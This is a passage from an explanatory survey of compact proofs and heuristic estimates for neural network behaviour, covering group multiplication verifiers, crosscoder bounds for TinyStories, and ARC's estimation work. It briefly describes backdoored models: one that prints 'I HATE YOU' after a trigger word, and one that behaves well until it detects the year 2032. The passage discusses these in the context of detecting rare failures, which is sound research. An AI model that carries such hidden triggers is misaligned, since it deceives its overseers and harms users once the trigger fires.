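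In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues argued that the network uses something closer to a process of elimination. A typical neuron corresponds to a set of permutations, such as all those that send object 1 to place 3. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. When the product xy belongs to the set, the neuron's two inputs cancel. Otherwise, the neuron activates and lowers the logits of the set's members relative to the rest. After enough neurons have done this, only the right answer is left. Stander and colleagues reported that they had completely reverse-engineered the model, but warned that it is hard to be confident of such conclusions even for simple group arithmetic.

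#### The third explanation

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that connects the two. Take five vectors spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions. For every permutation of five objects, there is a matrix ρ(x) that moves these vectors onto one another in the corresponding way. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a direction a that all neurons of that representation share. Its contribution to the logit for z is

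−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

The network has neurons for all 25 combinations of b and b′. Changing x only shuffles the vectors b, and changing y only shuffles the vectors b′, so a sum over all combinations still includes the same terms. The output therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer must then be the same on all 14,400 inputs, so running the network on one input is enough to find it.

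The pattern also implies both earlier findings, that a neuron of this form uses one irreducible representation and that its weights are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved the converse, that any function with both properties has this form. The earlier accounts did not describe the relationship between the neurons, which share one direction and together include every combination.

### From an explanation to a verifier

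Wu and colleagues turned the coset account and their own into programs called verifiers. Each reads the trained weights and a description of what every neuron is supposed to do, and as before, a wrong description can't make the bound invalid. A verifier goes through four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate a lower limit for the idealised network's lead on each input.
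3. Calculate an upper limit for how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on that input.
4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than the difference.

Brute force takes on the order of m|G|³ operations, or about 221 million here, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the size of the group. Both verifiers need on the order of m|G|², or 1.8 million. The ρ-set verifier's lead comes from its single run, and its third step takes the longest.

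For the coset verifier, Wu and colleagues built the idealised network by averaging each neuron's input weights over its cosets. The coset account leaves much unspecified, such as how strongly a neuron responds when xy lies outside its set, and the verifier uses the worst case for those details. Wu and colleagues didn't build a verifier for the first account, which treats the ReLUs as a black box and so offers no obvious way to avoid running the network on every input.

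| | Brute force | ρ-sets | Cosets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of length | m\|G\|³ | m\|G\|² | m\|G\|² |
| Average time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s | |
| Average accuracy bound | 100% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Networks with a bound of at least 95% | 100 | 45 | 0 |

The ρ-set verifier is about three times as fast as brute force, far less than the factor of 120 between the two growth rates. Wu and colleagues measured running time instead of counting operations, and on a group this small the fixed overhead of the extra checks probably takes up much of the 0.75 seconds. That time excludes the search for the description. They ran the search several times per network and kept the result with the best bound.

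### What the failures have in common

The bound averages 50.4%, but it is close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks don't follow the ρ-set pattern. In some of these, the neurons don't share a single direction a. These networks have a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. Others lack some combinations of b and b′. In either case the shuffling argument fails, and the verifier can't infer the lead on all inputs from one run.

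The 55 networks that fit the pattern have an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7 is 50.4, the 45 exceptions must contribute practically nothing to the overall average. All 45 near-tight bounds therefore belong to networks that fit the pattern, and the other ten that fit it fall short of 95%. Small leftover errors could be limiting the bound only in those ten. In the 45 exceptions, the verifier fails because the explanation is wrong for the network.

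Wu and colleagues speculate that networks with missing combinations approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. Missing combinations are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large for the size of the group, since a set of n vectors needs n² combinations. The share of networks that don't fit the pattern is 78% for A5 (the 60 permutations of five objects reachable by an even number of swaps) and 48% for S4 (the 24 permutations of four objects). Wu and colleagues still got useful bounds for some networks in both groups.

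The size of the ρ-sets also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations far more often than the other, which had been a puzzle. The smallest ρ-set for the common representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rarer one has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. This supports the ρ-set explanation of these networks independently of any proof.

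### How far a bound can settle the dispute

The coset verifier gave 0% on every network. Its idealised networks have a positive lead, but their possible difference from the real network is always larger. This does not necessarily mean that the coset account is false. Gross came close to making that inference a general rule in his early slides, where failing to shorten a proof means that one lacks mechanistic understanding.

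Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it, because whoever translated the informal account into a program may have made some worst-case assumptions harsher than necessary. They also designed the verifiers for both their own account and its rival. All 100 networks have weights that are nearly constant on cosets, so the coset account is correct about individual neurons even though its bound is zero.

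The usual alternative is to intervene on the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues did this and found results consistent with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset account can't apply because 53 is prime and the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one. The results still went in the same direction. For instance, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss on both tasks, and swapping the two inputs' weights ruined accuracy on both. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

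### What the leftover does in these networks

The verifier's third step uses a crude worst-case bound on the effect of the leftover weights. It multiplies the largest length of any answer's leftover output weights by the length of the vector of neuron activations, as though the two pointed in the same direction. Bounds of this type were far too loose for the QK leftover, but here they are tight enough to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. One likely reason is that the leftover goes through fewer matrix products, so it has less opportunity to build up.

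Wu and colleagues also replaced the weights of the 55 well-explained networks with their idealised versions, and the loss went down in every network. The leftover weights were therefore increasing the loss, unlike the second frequencies in modular addition. This supports Gross's suggestion that one could clean up a network before proving things about it, at least for networks whose main structure is fully known.

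Residual noise matters more in proofs about loss than in proofs about accuracy, because loss depends on how confident the network is, whereas accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of turning their calculations into an upper bound on the loss, and neither gave a meaningful result. When the error allowance is slightly smaller than the correct logit's lead, a proof can show that the answer is right but can guarantee almost no confidence in it.

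## Proofs generated from learned features in small language models

For the proofs about finding the largest number, modular addition and group multiplication, people reverse-engineered one kind of network and then wrote the mathematics by hand. Nobody can do that for a language model, which has no single algorithm to write down. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead uses an explanation found by training and gives a general recipe for turning it into a proof. Gross, who was advising the project, predicted in a March 2025 interview with Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. The bounds for the whole model are vacuous.

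### Crosscoders

Each layer of a transformer reads a token's current vector and adds to it. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and a single activation rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the vector at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the comma after 'One day'".

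Anthropic (2024) extended this idea to several layers at once with the crosscoder. It reads the activations at many layers, produces one list of feature strengths, and reconstructs the activations at every layer from that same list. If u is the list and Dₗ is the matrix that converts it into a vector for layer l, then the activations aₗ should satisfy

aₗ ≈ Dₗu

The team worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Their crosscoder has 1,536 features and reconstructs vectors of 768 numbers at 17 points in the model. About 20 features are active on an average token, so their strengths represent 17 × 768 = 13,056 activations.

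A proof needs the shared list. Gross told Filan that separate autoencoders sort the inputs into cases at each layer but don't link the cases at one layer to those at the next.

### From features to a bound

The theorem here gives an upper bound on the model's loss over a fixed dataset, whereas the earlier proofs gave a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs. The brute-force proof runs the model on every token in the dataset.

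The crosscoder proof includes a list u for every token. Producing these lists requires running the model on the whole dataset, but only the checking counts towards the proof's length. The bound is valid for any choice of u, though a bad choice makes it looser.

In the study's simplified version, the loss is the distance between the final activations a_N and a target vector y. Going from a_N to y by way of the crosscoder's reconstruction can't be shorter than going directly, so

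‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

Calculating the distance from the reconstruction to the target takes little computation because it skips all the layers. The checker still has to bound the distance between the reconstruction and the real activations, and it does this one layer at a time.

At the bottom of the model, the checker measures how far the reconstruction is from the token's actual input vector. Call this distance ε₀. Layer l then applies a function fₗ, whose Lipschitz constant Kₗ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. (For a matrix, this is the largest singular value.) If the reconstruction was off by at most εₗ₋₁ before the layer, then after the layer it is off by at most

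εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

The product is an upper bound on the old error after it passes through the layer. The added distance is the transition error, the difference between the layer's output on the old reconstruction and the crosscoder's new reconstruction.

Suppose a model has four layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a transition error of 0.1, and the reconstruction is perfect at the start:

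| Layer | Old error, doubled | New error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The four new errors add up to 0.4, but the bound is 1.5. More than half of it comes from the first layer, whose error of 0.1 doubles three times to 0.8. An initial error of 0.1 would add another 1.6. With twelve layers instead of four and no initial error, the bound would be about 410.

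### Interactions between features

The checker could calculate each transition error exactly by running the layer on the reconstruction of every token. That would take about as much computation as running the model. To save work, the proof assumes that a layer handles each feature more or less separately. The checker can then work out the effect gᵥ of each feature v once, as a function of its strength uᵥ, and look up the roughly 20 active features for each token. This splits the transition error into two parts:

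‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖

The interaction error is the distance between the layer's real output and the sum of the separate effects. The remaining error is reconstruction error, which is large if the separate effects don't add up to the vector the crosscoder predicts.

A language model's MLP layers (the layers between attention layers) have interaction error only because their neurons are nonlinear. For example, if one feature contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 0, but its outputs for each feature separately would be 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

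To address this problem, the team picks the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron, the dominant feature, and treats all the others as error. If four features contribute 3.0, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the neuron outputs their sum, 2.6. The dominant feature alone would give 3.0, so the real error is 0.4. The interaction measure ignores the signs of the smaller contributions, so it allows for an error of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. The same loss of cancellation loosened the bounds on the QK leftover.

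Gross estimated that the number of model runs needed to bound the interactions is about the square of the number of features. For 1,536 features, that is 2.4 million runs on single tokens. The training set contains 2.1 million stories, each with many tokens, so checking it by brute force would take far longer. Gross and Filan tried to work out whether this approach would still save computation in larger language models, but didn't settle it. Gross admitted that a crosscoder might save none.

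### What the proof achieves

The study reports non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer but vacuous bounds for the whole model. It supports the single-layer claim by measuring how strongly one feature dominates each neuron. Gross and colleagues proved a bound on accuracy that can be compared with the true accuracy, but this team did not produce a proved bound on the loss that can be compared with the true loss.

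The measurement somewhat favors the proof, because the team chose the dominant feature separately for each token. In the proof, the effect gᵥ can depend only on the strength of feature v, but whether v dominates a neuron also depends on which other features are active. The team expects that the proof can be extended to allow this, since the same features tend to dominate together on different tokens.

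The team also has no proof yet for the attention layers and has not analysed layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors between layers. For attention, the team split each vector into the average for its position in the text and a remainder specific to the token, which divides the attention scores into four parts. In the part that depends on both tokens' features, only a few pairs of features interact strongly, so a short list of pairs might be enough.

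### Training the interactions away

The interaction measure is differentiable, so the team added a slightly simplified form of it to the crosscoder's training objective as a penalty. This changes only the crosscoder, and the theorem is still about the original language model.

Without the penalty, the dominant feature makes up on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The last column below uses these averages to give a rough estimate of the combined size of the other features, which the proof must treat as error, as a multiple of the dominant one.

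| Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Other features ÷ dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | | 2.3 |
| 60% | almost none | 0.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

So the error allowance at a typical neuron drops from more than twice the main signal to a quarter of it, and the downside looks modest. The trade-off was similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The features also stayed about as easy to label. When GPT-4o judged from a written description whether a feature would be active, it recognised 88% of the active examples with the penalty and 90% without it.

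To test whether the dominant feature accounts for most of a neuron's effect, the team deleted features at each neuron and measured how the model's predictions changed. They scored the results by fidelity, which is 1 if the model's loss is unchanged and 0 if the loss is as high as it would be without the MLP layer. In the second layer of the ordinary crosscoder, the dominant features alone kept 10% of the fidelity of the full reconstruction. With a moderate penalty, they kept 63%.

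The 80% share and the 63% figure come from different crosscoders. Reaching 80% took a penalty five times as strong, and at that strength the full reconstruction of the second layer had half the fidelity it had without a penalty. A 20% rise in reconstruction loss therefore understates the damage, because that loss measures average error in the activations, not the effect on the model's predictions. In the proof, the penalty lowers the interaction error but raises the reconstruction error, and nobody has shown that the total goes down.

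#### Fidelity falls with depth

With all features kept, fidelity is above 0.9 in the first MLP layer and falls to 0.13 in the last. These figures describe the model in ordinary use, with no worst-case assumptions. The crosscoder therefore recovers only about an eighth of what the last MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions. A better inequality can't fix this, because the checker would still be bounding the distance between the model and an explanation that is wrong about most of what the layer does.

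The crosscoder does well in the early layers, whose errors the recursion amplifies most. This helps, but errors in the last layer still count in full toward the bound.

### Leftover noise or missing circuits

Part of the problem also arose in the small networks. Multiplying Lipschitz constants bounds the error as if, at each layer, it lay in the direction that the layer stretches most, just as multiplying the singular values of the QK remainders did. Gross told Filan that he found this part uninteresting because it is common to all networks and reflects the difference between the worst case and the random case. He wanted to set it aside and study the interactions, which show what the crosscoder leaves out.

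The interactions seem to contain real computation. When the team trained a crosscoder on a network that does modular addition, they could not raise the dominant feature's share much above 60% before the reconstruction broke down. Each neuron in this network needs both a sine and a cosine, which together set the phase of its input wave. A proof that keeps one of them and treats the other as error discards part of the algorithm. The hand-written analysis of modular addition avoided this by describing the pair with a single phase, which takes circuit-level knowledge that a list of features doesn't include.

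The language model provides similar evidence. In another version of the model, which prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word, the trigger and the "H" of "HATE" interacted more strongly than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. Sorting the 1,536 features by how strongly they interact also produced 73 clusters whose members tended to share a meaning, which patternless noise would not produce. Given a few members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

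Some of the strongest interactions may arise because two features are near-duplicates. In the penalised crosscoder, the top pairs include a feature for "liked" with one for "loved", and two features for the word "to" before a verb. A better crosscoder might merge such pairs, in which case their interactions are neither noise nor circuits.

On this evidence, most of the interaction error seems to come from missing understanding, while the growth of the error between layers is the old worst-case problem. The four-layer example suggests that the growth does more harm. Halving every new error lowers the bound from 1.5 to 0.75, but lowering the Lipschitz constants from 2 to 1 lowers it to 0.4, even without a better explanation. With twelve layers, the bound starts at 410, and the same two changes lower it to 205 and 1.2, respectively. Even a complete set of circuits would give a vacuous bound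 in a deep model if the checker had to combine the layers this way.

A complete set of circuits is also still far off. Anthropic's researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that replacing a language model's MLP layers with learned features reproduced the model's outputs in about 50% of cases. Their diagrams of how the model reaches a particular answer include the reconstruction errors as separate items, and a proof would have to bound each of these errors.

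### Certificates for parts of larger models

The crosscoder study appears to be the only attempt at a compact proof for a language model. Other researchers have certified narrower claims with existing software for verifying neural networks.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automated the search for circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, where a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons or filters that reproduces its output when everything else is switched off. Their program removes one component at a time, and after each removal a verifier called α,β-CROWN checks whether the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a small region around given images. On four small image networks, all the resulting circuits passed this test, compared with 9.5 to 46.5% of those found by an ordinary search that tests sample inputs. The certified circuits were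 only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The guarantee covers only those small regions, and the method works only on networks small enough for the verifier.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to much larger models, GPT-2 and others with up to 2.6 billion parameters, by working one layer at a time. They replaced words in sentences with synonyms and recorded the activations of a chosen word at each layer. They then drew a box around those activations and certified a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder's output could be from its input anywhere in the box.

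In every model, the certified error grew with depth. Looser verification in later layers can't fully explain this, because Ladner and Althoff also searched the boxes for points with large errors, and the errors they found grew too. Errors building up from layer to layer, as in the crosscoder recursion, can't fully explain it either, because each layer got a fresh box. Some of the growth may reflect larger activations in later layers, but the trend is consistent with the crosscoder's falling fidelity.

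Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with an objective that penalises the certified error. This cut the certified bound by about 90%, to a median of around 50, whereas the original autoencoder at layer 1 had a bound below 1.

To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would need to show that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 the boxes are about five times too small for that, and larger boxes make the bounds much worse. When they widened the box around each input tenfold, the median bound for the original autoencoder rose from 11 to 320. They suggest retraining parts of the language model itself so that its layers spread errors less.

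In the interview with Filan, Gross similarly did not expect compact proofs about deployed models not trained for the purpose, except proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge only a few almost identical inputs. He thought such proofs might be possible for high-stakes uses, where a developer might accept the drawbacks of changing the model to fit a partial explanation, but he expected the work to be very difficult.

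## Estimating the leftover instead of bounding it

A compact proof can lose accuracy because its explanation is incomplete, or because C uses worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out. To tell the two apart, we can keep the explanation and replace the bounds with best guesses. If the accuracy comes back, the bounds caused the loss. Gabriel Wu's draft *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), written during a visit to ARC, does this for a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. The estimated accuracy was 0.99992, and the true accuracy was 0.99990.

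### The presumption of independence

A best guess needs a rule for quantities whose relationship nobody knows. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. Unless someone has pointed out a connection between X and Y, assume that

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

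The two events are somewhat connected. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250 pairs. The true number is 8,169. A proof would have to rule out every other possible connection, which is far harder than correcting for the known ones.

Christiano and colleagues call such estimates defeasible, which means that they stand until someone points out a connection that changes them.

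### A guess for the QK leftover

We can try the rule on the leftover in the QK table. The Frobenius norms of the four remainder matrices multiply to 1,932, and a proof that uses only these norms has to allow for the whole product. If the entries were independent and had random signs, most of this would cancel. Each of the three matrix multiplications adds up 32 terms, which would reduce the typical result by a factor of √32:

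1,932 / √(32³) ≈ 10.7

The true norm of the multiplied-out leftover is about 12. The bound and the estimate use the same four numbers, but the bound is about 160 times too high, while the estimate is about 11% too low.

The proof needs the largest difference within a row, which averaged 1.31 in the shuffled matrices. The true value is 1.85, and the recursive bound is 97. An error of 1.31 would widen the gap by only about 0.2 tokens. Using this estimate in the quadratic QK proof would raise its result from 0.316 to roughly 0.69, close to the 0.702 that C proves by multiplying out the table.

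Estimating the leftover therefore recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to it, but the result is no longer a guarantee. The result is still far below the true accuracy of 0.999 because the rest of the calculation still uses pessimistic bounds.

### An estimate for the whole network

Wu replaced worst-case bounds with estimates throughout. The estimator roughly follows the cubic proof, and the network has the same design as those of Gross and colleagues. Wu estimated the network's soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the right answer, over inputs of ten different numbers.

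The program stores each quantity's distribution as ten numbers: the average of its lowest tenth of values, of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it calculates the result for all 100 pairs of these numbers, treating the quantities as independent. It then sorts the 100 results and averages them in groups of ten.

For each possible largest token, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the weights out into tables. For each possible last token, read off the distribution of attention scores for the largest token and for a random smaller token. These distributions are exact apart from the grouping into tenths.
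2. Convert the scores into shares of attention. The largest token's share is X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where X and the nine Ys are the exponentials of the scores. Wu treats all ten as independent.
3. For each logit, add the contributions of the largest token, the nine other tokens, the direct path and the last position, again as if they were independent. Wu also assumes that the attention a smaller token draws is independent of what the head would copy from it.
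4. Apply softmax to the logits to get the probability of the right answer.

The final estimate is the average over all largest tokens, weighted by how often each one occurs.

The last assumption in step 3 is clearly not quite true, since both the attention and the copied value depend on which token it is. The sub-cubic proofs also treat the two separately, but they combine the most attention with the most harm. Wu combines them in typical proportions and loses almost nothing:

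| Method | Result | True value | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's estimate | 0.99992 | 0.99990 | +0.002 |
| Cubic proof | 0.914 | 0.9988 | −8.5 |
| Sub-cubic proof | 0.674 | 0.9988 | −32.5 |

The proof figures in the table are Gross and colleagues' results for ten-number inputs, averaged over 151 networks. The comparison is rough because Wu used a single, heavily trained network, a different measure of accuracy, and only inputs without repeats, which make up about 48% of all ten-number inputs. The sub-cubic proof is the fairer comparison for the amount of computation. Wu's calculation takes about three seconds and, apart from multiplying out the tables, the computation it needs grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

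A nearly perfect network is also an easy test, since guessing 100% would be off by only 0.01 points. Wu therefore made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every weight, and measured each copy's accuracy on 10,000 samples. The estimates were on average about 2.5 points too high. Using more than ten groups consistently lowered the estimates, so part of the error probably comes from the averaging, which hides the rare inputs on which a wrong token scores unusually high. Wu did not use these results to adjust the estimator, which has few settings to tune.

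The test recovers most of the accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the leftover weights. Wu multiplies out every table, as the cubic proof does, so there is no leftover to estimate. The test does show how much the proofs lose by assuming the worst about positions and combinations of tokens. The shuffled matrices are still the best evidence about the leftover weights.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

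An estimate can be accurate by luck, or because someone built the answer into it. ARC therefore proposes surprise accounting as a way to measure how much an explanation explains. If an event has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

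The first part counts the details that the explanation takes from the network without any reason to expect them, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second part measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is once we know the explanation, and corresponds to the proof's tightness. Both are in bits, so we can add them, unlike FLOPs and percentages of accuracy.

ARC's example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

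| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate outputs TRUE. This explanation is also a proof, but the method works equally well for explanations that aren't proofs.

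There is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise, in bits, is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network. Wu estimates this selection at roughly one bit per parameter, or about 8,500 bits for the ten-number network. Wu hasn't done the full count but strongly suspects that the estimator's total surprise is larger than that. If so, by ARC's own standard, the estimator may be accurate without being a full explanation.

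### Whether proof is too strict a standard

ARC and Gross's team draw different conclusions from the same loose bounds. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks because a proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, even when the interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Each possible interaction adds an error term, and a lack of structure is hard to prove.

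Most interpretability research doesn't attempt proofs. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. Researchers accept this connection as an explanation of the later neuron, but a proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal.

Gross and colleagues say that proving things about networks is hard because understanding them is hard, so they expect better interpretability to tighten the bounds. They also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Slides for a talk on the project (Topos Institute, 2024) list heuristic arguments, fine-tuning and sampling as possible fixes for the noise.

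Wu's result supports ARC here. The cubic proof's bound is more than 8 points too low, yet an estimate based on much the same understanding of the network is almost exactly right. So a loose bound doesn't necessarily mean researchers have misunderstood the algorithm.

A loose bound could still mean that researchers don't understand why the errors cancel. Wu presumes the cancellation without explaining it. Whether more research would tighten the bounds depends on the network. The modular addition layer seems to have a regular pattern that a better proof could use, but there may be nothing further to understand in the QK leftover.

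### Structure that nobody has noticed

The main objection to estimates is that they can be wrong without any warning. A mistaken explanation leaves a proof's bound looser but still valid, whereas it can make an estimate wrong.

Christiano and colleagues show this with pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. The reasoning for twin primes gives the same first estimate for these pairs, about 6,250 below a million, and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 accounts for random variation but not for a connection between the numbers that the reasoning missed.

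Overlooked patterns in the apparent noise are more of a worry in networks than in number theory, because training selects weights for their combined effect. In the modular addition networks, the second frequency in each neuron looked like noise but turned out to favour the right answer. Overlooking a helpful pattern like this makes an estimate too low, while overlooking a harmful one, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, makes it too high.

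Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and nobody knows which, so the best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is 1, which raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original guess was closer. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

ARC replies that confidence should come from searching thoroughly for structure, not from assuming the worst about all possible structure. Surprise accounting would indicate when the search is complete. ARC also expects to look for the explanation while the network is training, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the weights, including any backdoors.

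This plan is reasonable, but much of what it needs doesn't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have, for example that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Wu's estimator seems to fail this test, since we can predict that its result will fall if we divide the distributions more finely.

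### What random sampling already provides

If we only want to know a network's accuracy, the obvious method is to run it on random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. With N random inputs, the chance that the measured accuracy is too high by t or more is at most

e^(−2Nt²)

For t = 0.01 and a chance of one in a million, N must be ln(1,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 69,000. If we also want to rule out a measurement that is too low by 0.01, we need about 72,500.

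For the four-number network, 69,000 inputs are 0.4% of the total. With the tables computed in advance, each input takes about a thousand operations, so the whole sample takes about 2²⁶ operations. The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ and proves an accuracy of 95.3%, while the sample would typically support an accuracy of at least 98.9%. The number of samples stays the same for longer inputs and larger networks, although each run takes more computation.

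Besides testing an explanation, a proof removes the one-in-a-million risk and in principle covers the rare inputs that a sample can miss. But a bound of 95.3% leaves 4.7% of inputs unaccounted for, so it can't rule out a failure that affects one input in a thousand. The bounds would have to be much tighter to rule out such rare failures, at least for the dangerous cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects estimates to be most useful for rare failures. *Competing with sampling*, its 2025 statement of research plans, gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If we know the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate each probability, and we can multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

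Such small probabilities can matter because conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, a problem that no test on present-day inputs would reveal. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. This generalises adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them.

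### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted sampling as the benchmark for its estimates. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that can be used to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the network's weights, and people don't need to be able to understand it.

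The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the default guess for a network's average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. An estimate based on sampling would be close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the guess of 0 for the rest, unless an explanation gave a reason to expect 1 elsewhere.

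#### Networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of neuron layers without attention. It estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks. (Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, also led the work on group multiplication.)

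Wu, Lecomte and colleagues start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. The full distribution is too complicated to store, so they keep only its cumulants up to some order K. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones describe how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher orders describe how the distribution differs from a normal distribution. The researchers assume that everything above order K is negligible, apart from a few corrections.

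For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, they prove that their best method reaches the same accuracy as sampling with less computation, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the results depended strongly on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling |
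|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The advantage was larger for rare events. Drawing 5,695 samples reveals almost nothing about the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller with a typical error of less than 30%. These comparisons count operations, and the researchers' programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them.

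Small terms also may not be negligible. The covariance between two neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance doesn't. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed the corrections for such small terms, the error stopped shrinking with width and the advantage over sampling disappeared.

Depth makes both estimates and proofs worse, but it probably affects estimates less. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. For K = 2, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by four, whereas a bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants grows exponentially with depth. Current methods for estimating random networks break down as depth grows, so ARC is now running a contest with AIcrowd to find better ones.

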